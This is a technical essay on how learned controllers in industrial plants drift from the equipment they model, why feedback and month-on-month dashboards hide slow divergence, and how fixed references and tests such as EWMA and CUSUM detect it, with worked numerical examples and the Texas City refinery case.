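The closed-loop identification error is the bias just described. It arises before deployment, because an unstable or safety-critical plant needs a controller running while the data are collected. The action error arises at deployment, when the network's commands move the plant into states that differ from those in the training data and its parameters are no longer the best ones. The tracking error occurs in networks that continue to learn. The best parameters change with the state of the plant, so the network's parameters always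 lag somewhat behind them.

Lippi derives a formula for the shift that the action error causes. Let θ̃ be the difference between the parameters the network has and the best ones for the task. Let Λ describe how strongly a change in parameters moves the plant in one time step, and Φ how much of an existing deviation remains after one step under feedback. The deviation Δx then follows

next Δx = Φ Δx + Λθ̃.

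When it has settled, both values of Δx are the same, and solving for it gives

Δx ≈ (I − Φ)⁻¹ Λθ̃,

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of 1. With a single variable, suppose the parameter error pushes the plant by 0.1 at each step. If half of any deviation remains after a step (Φ = 0.5), the plant settles 0.2 away from where it should be. If nine tenths remain (Φ = 0.9), it settles 1.0 away. The same error in the model is five times as harmful in a loop that recovers slowly.

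The analysis assumes that a baseline controller keeps the loop stable, which bounds the shift. Near the best operating point, the resulting cost grows with the square of the shift, so a shift a tenth as large adds only a hundredth of the cost. A record of costs would therefore reveal little in the early stages. Lippi's plant does not age, but the formula suggests that fouling would move the best parameters away from those of a frozen network, so θ̃ would grow even though no weight had changed.

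To illustrate the errors, Lippi simulated a Duffing oscillator, a system whose stiffness changes with displacement, as a simple model of an exoskeleton joint. A conventional proportional-derivative controller first followed a small sine wave with an amplitude of 0.3 for 150 samples. At that amplitude, the nonlinear part of the motion is at most about 1 per cent of the linear part. A small network trained on these data reached a mean squared error of 0.0001. Lippi then added the network's output to the controller's and made the system follow a much larger wave.

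With the network frozen, the system diverged in 64 of 100 runs. The figures below are averages over the other 36.

| Controller | Mean squared tracking error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.2037 |
| With the frozen network | 0.1218 |
| With a network that kept learning | 0.0044 |
| With a network that learned too slowly | 0.7096 |
| With a network that learned too fast | 19.3110 |

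In the runs that stayed stable, the frozen network outperformed the conventional controller, so an operator who saw only those runs would have had good reason to keep it. The table also shows that continued learning does not always fix the problem, because a badly chosen learning rate gave worse results than using no network.

Lippi also tested a method that avoids the identification bias. The frozen model still distorted the amplitude by 48 per cent, with a tracking error of 0.2122, which supports the claim that the action error is a separate problem.

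This evidence is limited, though. The formula is an approximation that holds only for small deviations, so it does not precisely describe the 64 runs that diverged. The experiment simulated a single moving joint, which is much simpler than a chiller plant with dozens of sensors. The network also began to act at the same time as the task moved to an amplitude that the training data did not cover. That gap in the training data would probably be enough to make a frozen network do badly at the new amplitude. Running the network at the original amplitude as well would have helped to separate the two effects.

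### When good control leaves too little to learn from

To keep learning, the network needs excitation, which is variation in the control inputs large enough to show how the plant responds. A controller that keeps the plant stable produces little of this variation, so the network has little data from which to learn how the plant behaves, a problem Lippi calls the "Identifiability Trap".

In the valve example, suppose an analyst estimates the gain as the slope of measured cooling against valve opening. Each cooling measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 units, and the opening varies with a standard deviation of s points. With n readings, the standard error of the slope is

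2 / (s√n).

With 100 readings and a spread s of 10 in the valve opening, the standard error of the estimated gain is 0.02, so a fall in gain from 1.0 to 0.8 is easy to detect. If the controller holds the valve so steady that s = 0.5, the standard error rises to 0.4, twice the size of the fall. Getting back to 0.02 would take 40,000 readings, or about 139 days at one every five minutes, and the gain would keep changing during that time. Dividing the cooling by the valve opening gives the gain immediately, but only if the relation passes through zero and both meters are accurate, because an unknown constant offset in either meter makes the ratio wrong.

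In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues tested the value of excitation at a large Google data centre. They fitted the same kind of linear model to three data sets and let each model control the server floor's fans and water valves for about a day. The first data set came from three hours in which the fans and valves moved at random within safe limits. The second came from a week of operation under the existing PID controllers and was 56 times as large. The third came from three hours in which a controller chose whatever seemed best given the data so far, without deliberate exploration.

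When temperature and pressure were close to target, the cost of power and water averaged 110.2 with the model trained on random movement, 117.9 with the one trained on PID records and 140.4 with the third. Water temperature and server load differed between the test days, but the models ranked in the same order in all four combinations of the two that the team compared. The PID controllers had kept the air leaving each cooling unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water. The researchers suggest that the model trained on PID records may have learned this fixed difference instead of the effect of the fans and valves.

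Luo and colleagues had a similar difficulty with records from the old rules, which had hardly varied some actions. Their model had a good prediction score, but its predictions often did not change when they changed the proposed actions. Such a model would be useless for choosing between actions, and its average error would not reveal the problem. The team therefore tested how the model responded to each change. For instance, they changed a chiller setpoint by 0.5°F, left all other inputs alone and checked whether predicted energy use moved as engineers expected. They built a few dozen such checks and sometimes accepted a higher prediction error to get better responses to the actions.

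A model can also lose this ability after deployment if it keeps learning from a plant whose state hardly changes. Lazic and colleagues updated their model only with examples whose prediction error exceeded two standard deviations, so that steady-state data would not overwhelm it. This rule seems sensible over a few days, but a slow drift would at first produce mostly smaller errors, which the rule discards. They note that a long-running system might need renewed exploration to deal with drift, but they did not test this.

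### Where the protection of feedback ends

An engineer could fairly call masking a side effect of a working loop. In the valve example, feedback kept the room at the right temperature for months while the model was wrong. Without feedback, the room would have become too warm, which would have made the fouling easier to detect. The heating controller in Madrid also kept the house comfortable despite errors in how its simulator modelled the spring sun. For most operators, good control is worth the added difficulty of detecting model errors, provided they know the limits of that trade-off.

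*Physical AI* attributes the limits of feedback to sensing, actuation and the speed of the loop. If a thermometer reads 1°C too low, the controller holds the room 1°C too warm while the displayed error is zero. A cooling valve that is already fully open cannot respond to further heat. A loop that takes ten minutes to react gives little protection against a server load that doubles in one minute. Feedback also protects only the variable it controls, so it does not prevent a poor setpoint from wasting energy.

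Learning can make the model less accurate once equipment reaches a limit. Dehghani and colleagues warn that adaptive controllers typically assume they have enough control authority, and can misinterpret the errors that appear when they don't. Suppose the fouled valve is fully open and delivering 80 units, while the controller's command has risen to 120 per cent. If the log records the command but not the valve's actual position, the gain appears to be 80/120, or 0.67, instead of 0.8. A model trained on that log would call for larger openings than necessary, even after the load had fallen.

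Gradual damage can also bring a loop closer to instability without much visible effect. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) reports 247 flights of a small four-rotor drone with 0, 10 or 15 per cent of a propeller blade missing. With 10 per cent missing, the drone followed nearly the same path as when undamaged. At 15 per cent, it occasionally lost control in demanding conditions, and at around 30 per cent it did so consistently.

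The researchers looked for a warning in the rotor speeds, which reflect the control effort. They measured lag-1 autocorrelation, which is how closely each reading resembles the one before. A system near instability recovers slowly from small disturbances, so successive readings become more alike. In the simplest case, this statistic equals Φ in Lippi's formula, and as it rises towards 1, the same model error will push the plant further off course.

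Autocorrelation rose with damage, but modestly at first. A value from a drone with 10 per cent damage exceeded one from an undamaged drone about 59 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. At 15 per cent damage, the figure was 76 per cent. The method needs no model of the drone, which is an advantage when the model may be wrong. It does not identify the cause of the change or show how close the system is to failure. It also needs measurements from a healthy period for comparison, which an operator who starts recording after a plant has fouled would not have.

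## Why do backward-looking dashboards miss slow divergence?

A dashboard usually compares a plant's current performance with its recent performance. When performance declines slowly, it was already almost as low in the recent past, so the comparison shows little change. An operator may miss the drift despite having all the data needed to detect it, because the dashboard compares periods that are too close together in time.

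### A dashboard after a year of drift

Designs vary, but many dashboards combine a trailing average, a month-on-month comparison, a fixed alert threshold and a count of incidents. Suppose an operator builds one for the drifting plant in the first section's numerical example. Its daily energy residual has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the mean rises by 0.02 points a day from day 0. Leaving out random noise, the dashboard would show this on day 365:

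| Display | Reading |
|---|---|
| Average residual over the last 30 days | 7.0 points |
| Change from the previous 30 days | +0.6 points |
| Status (red if the average exceeds 10 points) | Green |
| Incidents in the past year | 0 |

The plant now uses about 7 per cent more energy than the frozen model predicts. An engineer who remembered that the average residual used to be zero would probably want to know why, but one who joined last month would see a steady figure, a small change and a green light. If the dashboard displayed total energy use instead of the residual, this excess would be hard to see, because the weather can move the total by much more. Incident counts can also miss a decline, since working control loops can mask it until the equipment runs out of capacity.

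### Why adjacent months always differ by the same amount

Let s be the drift per day and W the number of days in each averaging window. On day t, the centre of the latest window lies (W − 1)/2 days in the past, so its expected average is

s(t − (W − 1)/2).

The window before it has its centre W days earlier, and its expected average is

s(t − W − (W − 1)/2).

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

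sW.

Once both windows lie within the drift, the expected difference between them does not depend on the day t, however far the model has diverged from the plant. With s = 0.02 points per day and W = 30 days, the expected difference is 0.6 points in both the third month and the thirtieth.

Whether an operator would notice 0.6 points depends on the noise. The difference between two 30-day averages has a standard error of

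5 × √(1/30 + 1/30) = 1.29 points.

An operator who checks every 30 days makes about 120 checks in ten years. To get one false alarm in that time, the operator must set the threshold at a level that an unchanged plant exceeds once in 120 checks. For normally distributed noise, that is 2.4 standard errors, or about 3.1 points. The drift raises the expected difference to 0.6 points, which is 1.9 standard errors below the threshold, so each check has a 2.7 per cent chance of raising the alarm. The expected wait is 1/0.027, or about 37 checks, which takes three years. By then the mean residual has passed 20 points.

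The calculation treats successive checks as independent, although each month appears in two of them, once as the newer month and once as the older. Correcting for this shortens the wait by only about a month. The calculation also assumes that the drift continues at a constant rate for three years. In a real plant, someone would probably notice a 20 per cent excess on the energy bill before the rule detected the drift, so the result is best read as a measure of how weak the rule is.

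Longer windows help a good deal because the expected difference grows in proportion to W, while the noise falls as 1/√W. For adjacent 90-day windows, the expected difference is 1.8 points and the standard error is 0.75. Quarterly checks with the same false-alarm interval would detect the drift after about six months. The drawback is that adjacent quarters fall in different seasons.

### Comparing with a period that stays fixed

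The cancellation happens only because the reference moves. If the operator compares each new month with the 90 days before day 0, the expected difference grows by 0.6 points with every check. The standard error is 5 × √(1/30 + 1/90), or 1.05 points, so the threshold is about 2.5 points. The alarm comes after 4.6 checks on average, or about 140 days, when the mean residual is just under 3 points.

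The table compares several rules, each set to give about one false alarm in ten years. It assumes independent days and no seasonal pattern.

| Comparison | Threshold | Average detection delay | Mean residual by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day's residual with zero | 17.3 points | 260 days | 5.2 points |
| 30 days with the previous 30 | 3.1 points | 1,100 days | 22 points |
| 90 days with the previous 90 | 1.5 points | 180 days | 3.6 points |
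| 30 days with the same 30 a year earlier | 3.1 points | 150 days | 3.0 points |
| 30 days with a fixed 90-day reference | 2.5 points | 140 days | 2.8 points |

Even the crude rule for single days finds the drift four times as fast as the month-on-month comparison, because it measures from a point that does not move. The year-on-year comparison also has a moving reference, but throughout the first year that reference lies before the drift began. After that, the expected difference stops growing, at 7.3 points. (Tests that accumulate small errors from day to day can do better than any of these, as the next section explains.)

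A fixed reference contains some error, which affects every later check. In the example, its standard error is 0.5 points. If the 90-day reference were 0.5 points too low, false alarms would occur every five to six years. If it were 0.5 points too high, they would occur nearly two centuries apart, and real drift would take longer to detect. The ten-year figure is right only for the false-alarm rate averaged over many possible reference periods. A longer reference period would reduce the problem if the plant was stable throughout.

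Retraining can bring back a moving reference without anyone choosing one. Suppose a retrained model follows the average of the last 60 days. Its predictions then rise with the plant's energy use, about 30 days behind, and the residual settles at around 0.6 points however badly the plant has fouled. The 2022 cooling controller kept its older records, so its predictions would have followed more slowly, but daily retraining has the same tendency. To measure how far the plant has moved, an operator also needs to keep a frozen copy of an early model and compute residuals from it. The retrained model's residuals show only whether the current model still predicts well.

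Choosing a baseline seems to be a common difficulty. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which drew on three workshops and 87 papers for NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list as a gap in current practice both performance baselines and the deviations that should trigger a review. They list detecting drift as a barrier. They focus on generative AI but consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning. For industrial systems, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to establish and maintain a "known good state". This is close to a fixed reference if the operator records it while the plant is healthy and does not keep updating it.

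### Correlated days

All of these figures assume independent days, but seven days of the same hot weather contain less information than seven scattered ones. If neighbouring days have a correlation of ρ, which fades by the same factor with each further day, then n days are worth roughly

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent days. At ρ = 0.7, 30 days count for 30 × 0.3/1.7, or about five. (The formula is an approximation for long windows; the exact figure for 30 days is 5.8.)

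An operator who ignored this and kept the 3.1-point threshold for comparing adjacent months would get a false alarm about every seven months instead of every ten years. Raising the threshold to 6.8 points would restore the ten-year interval, but the drift would then take nearly six years to detect. The fixed reference would be affected much less, with its threshold rising to about 5.8 points and its average detection delay to between seven and eight months.

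Measuring more often would not help if the errors come from the weather. A plant that logs its power every five minutes collects 8,640 readings in 30 days, but together they contain only as much information as one independent reading per weather spell. A dashboard that treated all 8,640 as independent would report far too small a margin of error.

### Seasons

Seasonal changes are a particular problem for fixed references. Suppose the model handles weather imperfectly, so the average residual swings from 3 points below its yearly mean in winter to 3 above it in summer. Neighbouring months then differ by up to 1.5 points without any drift, two and a half times the 0.6 points that the drift contributes. A summer month would exceed a fixed winter reference by nearly 6 points, so the alarm would go off every year even at a healthy plant.

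Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier removes patterns that repeat every year, but it requires a year of residuals from the same model, which many new controllers don't have. An operator could run the frozen model over older logs to fill the gap, but residuals on the model's own training records tend to be too small, which would make later months look worse than they are. A mild summer followed by a hot one could also produce a difference unrelated to the equipment. Comparing days with similar weather and load is often more reliable than comparing dates, though it leaves fewer days in each comparison.

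### Late outcomes and lagging averages

A trailing average describes the plant as it was half a window ago. With a 30-day window, the lag is 14.5 days, during which the example drifts by only 0.3 points. With a 365-day window, the lag is serious, and on day 365 the average shows only half the true drift. Annual averages are popular in energy reporting because they remove the seasons, but they respond slowly to a decline.

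Outcomes may also arrive late. The 2022 cooling controller predicted average power over 15 minutes, so its operators could check each prediction almost at once. A verified monthly energy statement might take several weeks. If an outcome arrives 45 days late, the alarm is delayed by 45 days, during which the example drifts by another 0.9 points. That delay is tolerable for slow drift, but a sudden fault would cause a month and a half of bad operation before anyone saw the first evidence.

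The outcomes needed to score a model's predictions can arrive late or never. CISA and ASD's ACSC give a fictional example of a model that should predict generator failures 30 days in advance. Nobody can score its warnings until the 30 days have passed, and if the maintenance team rightly replaces the suspect part, nobody will ever learn whether it would have failed. A dashboard that scores only known outcomes would then leave out most of the cases in which staff followed the model's advice. Rao and colleagues report the same problem across many uses of AI, where true outcomes are often delayed, costly or unavailable.

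### Totals that hide one failing unit

Suppose ten chillers share the load equally and one causes all of the drift in the example. That chiller's residual rises by 0.2 percentage points a day, so after 100 days it uses 20 per cent more energy than predicted, while the plant as a whole uses only 2 per cent more.

Monitoring each chiller separately makes a single faulty one easier to find, though the gain is less than tenfold because single machines are noisier. If the ten random errors are independent, each has a standard deviation of 5 × √10, or about 16 points. Watching ten series also creates ten times as many chances of a false alarm, so each threshold has to rise from 2.4 standard errors to 3.1. With a fixed 90-day reference, the expected difference reaches its threshold after about 67 days for the faulty chiller and about 141 days for the plant total. If hot weather affects all ten machines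 together, their errors are not independent, but an engineer can remove much of the shared noise by subtracting the average of the other nine from each machine's series.

Yearly totals can also hide an error confined to one operating mode. A chiller plant might use 5 per cent of its energy in a mode that runs only on certain cold days. If the model's error in that mode reached 20 per cent, the yearly total would change by only 1 per cent. The operator would have to separate the data by mode to see the error, and might then have only a few days of data.

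An operator can divide the data only so finely before false alarms become too frequent. Ten chillers in four modes at three times of day make 120 series. If each series keeps the original threshold of one false alarm in ten years, a healthy plant would produce one a month. Dividing first by the units and modes in which engineers expect faults would keep the number of false alarms manageable.

### What a year without incidents proves

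An incident count of zero is reassuring, but a short calculation shows how little it rules out. Suppose serious failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT).

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5 per cent. Then λT = ln 20, which is very nearly 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is

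3/T.

After one year (8,760 hours) without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3.4 per 10,000 hours, or three a year. A controller that averaged three failures a year would still have a one-in-twenty chance of getting through a given year without one. To lower the bound to one failure in ten years, the operator would need 30 years without a failure, or perhaps one such year at each of 30 similar sites.

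By the "rule of three", a year without failures is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to three failures a year. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* presents this rule to surgeons, who may judge a new technique safe because their first patients had no complications. The rule is less reassuring for a learned controller, because drift may have changed the failure rate during the year. If the rate rose steadily from zero, the same record would allow a rate of six failures a year by the end.

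The bound is easy to misuse in the other direction. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that an upper bound chosen for caution can backfire when people use it in further decisions, and that it is better to include whatever else they know. Suppose similar controllers had two failures in 40 site-years. Adding one year without a failure gives two in 41, or about one failure per 20 site-years, which is far more useful than "at most three a year". But this estimate depends on how similar the sites are, and a new type of controller may have no similar predecessors.

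*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that summing several such bounds gives an even more pessimistic estimate. If ten sites each go a year without a failure, each has an upper bound of three failures a year, which sums to 30 for the fleet. But the fleet as a whole also had no failures that year, so its bound is three.

### Texas City and the wrong indicators

Long before anyone gave a learned model control of a refinery or chemical plant, the process industries had learned that safety records can be misleading. On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers had overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid while starting up a unit. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated, and its report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), describes what the refinery's managers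 had been measuring.

In July 2004, the refinery told a senior BP executive that its rate of recordable injuries was its "best ever". But incidents in which hazardous material escaped from equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over the same period, the share of process-safety action items that staff had closed fell from 95 to 79 per cent, against a target of 90. BP executives considered intervening further there but did not, because the injury rate had improved. An independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker also concluded that BP had misread its injury figures, according to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*.

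The refinery's computer records contained more specific warnings. In 15 of the 19 startups since April 2000, including the final one, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of the level transmitter. Level and pressure both stayed within their limits in only one of the 19. Managers had access to these records, but nobody investigated the 18 earlier startups or treated them as abnormal. A new startup that resembled the previous few would have looked normal, much as a month of slow drift looks normal when compared with the month before.

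About 16 minutes before the explosions, the transmitter showed the liquid level at roughly 8 feet and gradually falling, when it was actually at 158 feet and rising. The operator believed the reading, partly because he expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up.

This case only partly supports the argument about dashboards. Injury rates failed as a warning mainly because they measured slips and falls instead of the risk of an explosion, so more frequent injury statistics would not have helped. The count of escapes was a backward-looking measure too, but it did rise before the accident. The investigators also selected the relevant figures after the accident, knowing the outcome. A single disaster cannot show how often similar figures worsen at refineries where nothing explodes.

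### Leading indicators for a controller

Safety engineers distinguish lagging indicators from leading ones. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines a lagging indicator as one that shows that a desired safety outcome has failed or has not been achieved. It defines a leading indicator as one that comes from routine checks of whether staff carry out the actions on which safety depends. The escapes at Texas City are a lagging indicator and the closure of action items is a leading one. The CSB repeats a common comparison of relying only on lagging indicators to driving by the rear-view mirror.

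For a learned controller, the HSE's definition suggests leading indicators such as these:

| Leading indicator | What a poor figure could mean |
|---|---|
| Sensor calibrations completed on time | The model may be acting on false readings |
| Heat-exchanger cleanings overdue | The plant may no longer match the training data |
| Equipment and load changes reported to the model's maintainers | Nobody has checked the model under the new conditions |
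| Time since the last test of the fallback controller | A handover might fail when the operator needs it |
| Drift alarms investigated within a week | Staff may have stopped trusting the alarms |

Useful lagging indicators include the number of commands that the building's own safety checks reject, takeovers by the fallback controller, and operator overrides. Under the HSE's definition, a lagging indicator can record events that cause no damage, as long as they reveal a failure in an important safeguard. The residual is a lagging measure of the model, because the prediction has already been wrong, but it may give an early warning about the plant.

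The HSE recommends choosing one leading and one lagging indicator for each critical safeguard, a method it calls "dual assurance". For sensor accuracy, an operator might track overdue calibrations alongside the errors that technicians find when they calibrate. If every calibration is on time but the errors keep growing, the calibrations are too far apart.

Pairing matters because staff can complete a check on paper without doing the work. Texas City's managers certified every year that the startup procedures were up to date, although they were not. The closure rate for action items fell after the company removed it from the bonus formula in 2003, which suggests that the bonus had encouraged staff to close items. A high closure rate during the bonus years may therefore have partly reflected how readily staff marked items as closed.

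Both kinds of indicator are now standard in the industry. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* describes a 2010 US standard that sorts them into four tiers, two suitable for public reporting and two for use within a facility. CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013) records that BP told investigators it had begun tracking overdue inspections and tests along with fires, explosions and escapes. This shows that the industry adopted the new indicators, but not that they prevented accidents.

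### In defence of dashboards

Dashboards are good at catching abrupt faults. If a valve jams and the residual jumps by 20 points, a 15-point daily threshold has an 84 per cent chance of catching it on the first day. A jump of 5 points would usually not trigger that threshold. If it happened at the start of a month, the month-on-month comparison would have a 93 per cent chance of catching it, but only at the next check. After that, both months being compared contain the fault and the difference returns to zero, so an operator who dismisses the first alarm may not get another.

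Operators also understand averages and thresholds and can check them by hand, which is an advantage over a more sensitive test that they can't interpret. CISA and ASD's ACSC give an example of how to monitor a predictive-maintenance model, which includes real-time dashboards, preferably on the screens operators already use. The example pairs the dashboards with statistical process control that looks for outliers in the predicted downtime. Looking for outliers makes sense for sudden faults, but a model that drifts by 0.02 points a day produces few unusual values in its first months.

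The simplest fix is to add a line to the existing chart showing the average from the reference period, and to report the distance from that line next to the monthly change. In the example, this cuts the detection delay from three years to under five months without a new sensor or model. Someone then has to decide when to move the line. After an overhaul or a large change in load, the old reference no longer describes a healthy plant, and keeping it would produce constant alarms. But an operator who resets it every quarter is using a moving reference again and will miss slow drift. Recording the reason for each reset and continuing to plot the original line would at least let later engineers see how far the plant has moved in total.

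## Which tests find a slow change in prediction errors?

Once outcomes are in, several standard tests can detect a slow rise in the residuals. The main difference between them is how much use they make of older data. The numerical example from the earlier sections shows what this is worth. Its daily residuals have a standard deviation of 5 points, and their mean climbs from zero by 0.02 points a day. Unless the text says otherwise, days are independent and each test has the setting that gives one false alarm in ten years on average. (Even then, the chance of a false alarm in any single year is nearly 10 per cent.)

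### Single days and weighted averages

Write r for the residual on day t, μ for its average level while the plant is healthy, and σ for its standard deviation. A Shewhart chart, the oldest tool of factory quality control, raises an alarm when

r > μ + Lσ.

*Modeling and detecting change in temporal networks* (2016) follows the usual procedure of estimating μ and σ from a fixed initial period and setting limits at μ ± 3σ. A ten-year false-alarm interval requires a limit of L = 3.46 standard deviations. The chart then takes about 260 days to detect the example's drift, because it tests each residual on its own and ignores any earlier run of slightly high values.

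Engineers often add run rules, such as an alarm when four of five successive values pass a lower limit. On a ramp of 0.0056 standard deviations per step, a four-of-five rule reduces the average delay from the plain chart's 137 steps to 105, according to 1991 figures in Knoth's software documentation. Extra rules can also cause more false alarms, so an operator who adds one should recalculate the limits.

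The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) keeps a fading memory of the past. Each day it moves a fraction λ of the way towards the new residual:

new average = (1 − λ) × old average + λr.

The exponentially weighted moving average starts at μ, and its standard deviation settles at σ√(λ/(2 − λ)). With λ = 0.05, that is 0.8 points, and an alarm threshold about 2.5 points above μ gives the ten-year interval between false alarms. When the error rises steadily, the moving average lags by (1 − λ)/λ = 19 days, or 0.38 points in the example. The mean detection delay is about 110 days.

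A smaller λ removes more noise but adds lag, so it suits smaller changes. *The Case against Generally Weighted Moving Average (GWMA) Control Charts* (2021) found that λ = 0.152 beat 0.25 for a sudden shift of half a standard deviation. More elaborate versions seem to add little. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) concludes that averaging the average a second or third time is not worth the effort. *Another look at synthetic-type control charts* (2021) recommends the plain EWMA for shifts of up to 1.5 standard deviations, and an EWMA with an added Shewhart limit for large ones.

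### CUSUM, recomputed for the example

A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) adds up excesses. Its statistic C starts at zero, and each day

new C = max(0, old C + (r − μ)/σ − k).

The chart raises an alarm when C reaches a threshold h. Each day it subtracts a small allowance k from C, so that C tends to fall while the plant is healthy. With k = 0.25, residuals of 4, −1 and 6 points on three successive days take C to 0.55, 0.10 and 1.05. The floor at zero prevents a long good period from offsetting a later decline.

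*Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of lecture slides from the University of the Aegean, gives the standard setting for k as half the shift that the operator most wants to detect. This is because the log-likelihood ratio, which measures a day's evidence for a shift of δ standard deviations, is proportional to (r − μ)/σ − δ/2. An allowance of 0.25 therefore targets a shift of half a standard deviation, or 2.5 points, which the example reaches after about four months.

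A common approximation for the false-alarm interval in days is

(e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / 2k², where b = h + 1.166.

With k = 0.25 and h = 11.1, this comes to about 3,630 days, or ten years.

Without noise, C would stay at zero until day 62.5, when the mean residual passes the allowance of 1.25 points. It would then grow as 0.002(t − 62.5)² and reach 11.1 on day 137. The average alarm comes sooner because random noise often holds C above zero before day 62, so the climb starts from a higher level. The R documentation for *xDcusum.arl* reproduces exact figures that F. F. Gan published in 1992. For k = 0.25, h = 8 and a ramp of 0.005 standard deviations a step, the average delay is 76 steps, compared with 107 without noise. A numerical approximation that agrees closely with Gan's figure gives an average delay of about 108 days for the example.

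The comparison below gives every test the exact starting level.

| Test | Alarm threshold | Average delay | Mean residual by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart chart, single days | 17.3 points | 260 days | 5.2 points |
| 30-day average, checked monthly | 2.2 points | 120 days | 2.4 points |
| EWMA, λ = 0.05 | 2.5 points | 110 days | 2.2 points |
| CUSUM, k = 0.25 | C = 11.1 | 110 days | 2.2 points |

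CUSUM detects the change less than two weeks sooner than a plain monthly average. Keeping the reference fixed matters far more, since comparing each month with the one before takes about three years to detect the change. CUSUM is also slow with a moving reference. Suppose retraining the model on the last 60 days keeps the mean residual at 0.6 points. That is below the allowance, so C keeps falling back to zero and an alarm takes about 600 days on average.

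Changes that ramp up have received less attention than sudden ones. In *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes*, Zou, Liu and Wang (2009) point out that most charts target a constant shift, although drift is frequent in industry, and compare how five schemes handle drift. In *Comparison of the CUSCORE, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts*, Han and Tsung (2005) make a similar comparison for processes under feedback control. CUSCORE weights each residual by the expected shape of the change, which helps if an engineer can predict that shape. Fouling that speeds up or pauses would reduce this advantage.

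### When nobody knows the starting level

The Shewhart chart, the EWMA and CUSUM all need μ, which in practice an operator has to estimate. CUSUM is particularly sensitive to an error in the estimate because it adds that error every day. If the estimate is 0.5 points too low, which is about one standard error for a 90-day reference period, CUSUM gives a false alarm about every two years instead of every ten. If it is 0.5 points too high, the interval rises to about 60 years, but real drift takes longer to detect. The same error has less effect on the monthly comparison with a fixed 90-day reference.

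The Page-Hinkley test avoids the problem by replacing μ with the running mean of all residuals so far. It adds up

r − running mean − allowance,

and raises an alarm when the total has risen far enough above its lowest point. This is CUSUM with an estimated starting level. The drawback is that drift also raises the running mean. If the drift begins on the first day of monitoring, the running mean rises half as fast as the residual, so only half of the drift remains visible. With the settings above, the noise-free path then crosses the threshold around day 230 instead of day 137. After a healthy year of data it crosses around day 150. Page-Hinkley is therefore a reasonable choice for a plant with a long stable record, and a poor one for a controller that may have started to drift at commissioning.

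Adaptive windowing (ADWIN), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, also needs no starting level. It keeps a window of recent values and tries many ways of cutting it into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. If the two averages differ by more than a limit, the algorithm reports a change and drops the older part. For values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a common form of the limit is

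√(2v ln(2/δ′)/m) + 2 ln(2/δ′)/(3m), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

Here v is the variance in the window, and δ′ is the user's chosen error rate δ divided by the window's length. The window grows while nothing changes, so the user doesn't have to choose its length.

ADWIN's conservative limit makes it slow to detect a gradual drift. Suppose the operator scales residuals between −25 and +25 points to the required range, sets δ to 0.002 and has one healthy year in the window. Without noise, the averages would then differ by enough to trigger an alarm only after about a year of drift. Nearly half of that delay comes from the limit's second term, which protects against extreme values that are very rare in the example's data. This is not a strict comparison with CUSUM, because the false-alarm interval is not matched to ten years here.

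When ADWIN raises an alarm, it drops the older data and keeps only values from the drifting plant, which become the reference for its next comparison. This is useful for a model that should adapt, but an operator who wants to know how far the plant has moved in total needs to keep the discarded averages. Ali and colleagues plan to add adaptive-window monitoring to their hotel system.

### How fast any test can be

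A better formula cannot remove the delay altogether. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the classical limit. For a false-alarm interval of F observations, the worst-case average delay is at least about

ln(F) / I,

where I is the information in one observation: the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of the change, once the change has happened. For a constant shift of δ standard deviations in normally distributed residuals, I = δ²/2. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations, or 1 point in the example, gives I = 0.02. Ten years of daily data give ln(3,650) = 8.2, so the formula yields 410 days.

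That figure is too high, because the formula is accurate only when F is very large, and ten years of daily data is not enough for so small a shift. The delay version of the CUSUM approximation used above gives about 170 days for k = 0.1 and a ten-year interval. Xie and colleagues note that a slight variant of CUSUM is exactly optimal for the worst-case delay, so about 170 days is close to the real limit. The formula is still useful for showing how the delay depends on F and the size of the shift. Tolerating more false alarms shortens the delay only a little, because the formula uses the logarithm of F but the square of the shift's size.

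A single demonstration can make detection look faster than it usually is. Xie and colleagues show a simulated series in which the mean shifts by 0.1 standard deviations, too little to see by eye, and CUSUM detects the shift after 60 samples. By the same approximations, that chart would take about 250 samples on average to detect the shift and would give a false alarm about every 1,000 samples.

Reducing noise is the most effective way to shorten the delay. If the standard deviation of the residuals fell from 5 points to 2.5, the limit for a constant 1-point shift would drop from about 170 days to 60. The benefit is smaller for a ramp, where CUSUM with suitable settings would need about 70 days instead of 108, because much of the delay comes from waiting for the drift to grow. More frequent readings help only when they do not share the same weather error.

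A better correction for weather can reduce the noise. Engineers should check, though, that an improved error score really reflects less scatter. Ali and colleagues retrained the model that estimates what their hotel would have used under its old controls. The root-mean-square daily error fell from 8.56 to 6.49 per cent, and the error in the period's total fell from 6.05 to 1.38 per cent. A root-mean-square error combines a constant offset with the scatter around it, so the two can be separated:

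√(8.56² − 6.05²) = 6.1 and √(6.49² − 1.38²) = 6.3.

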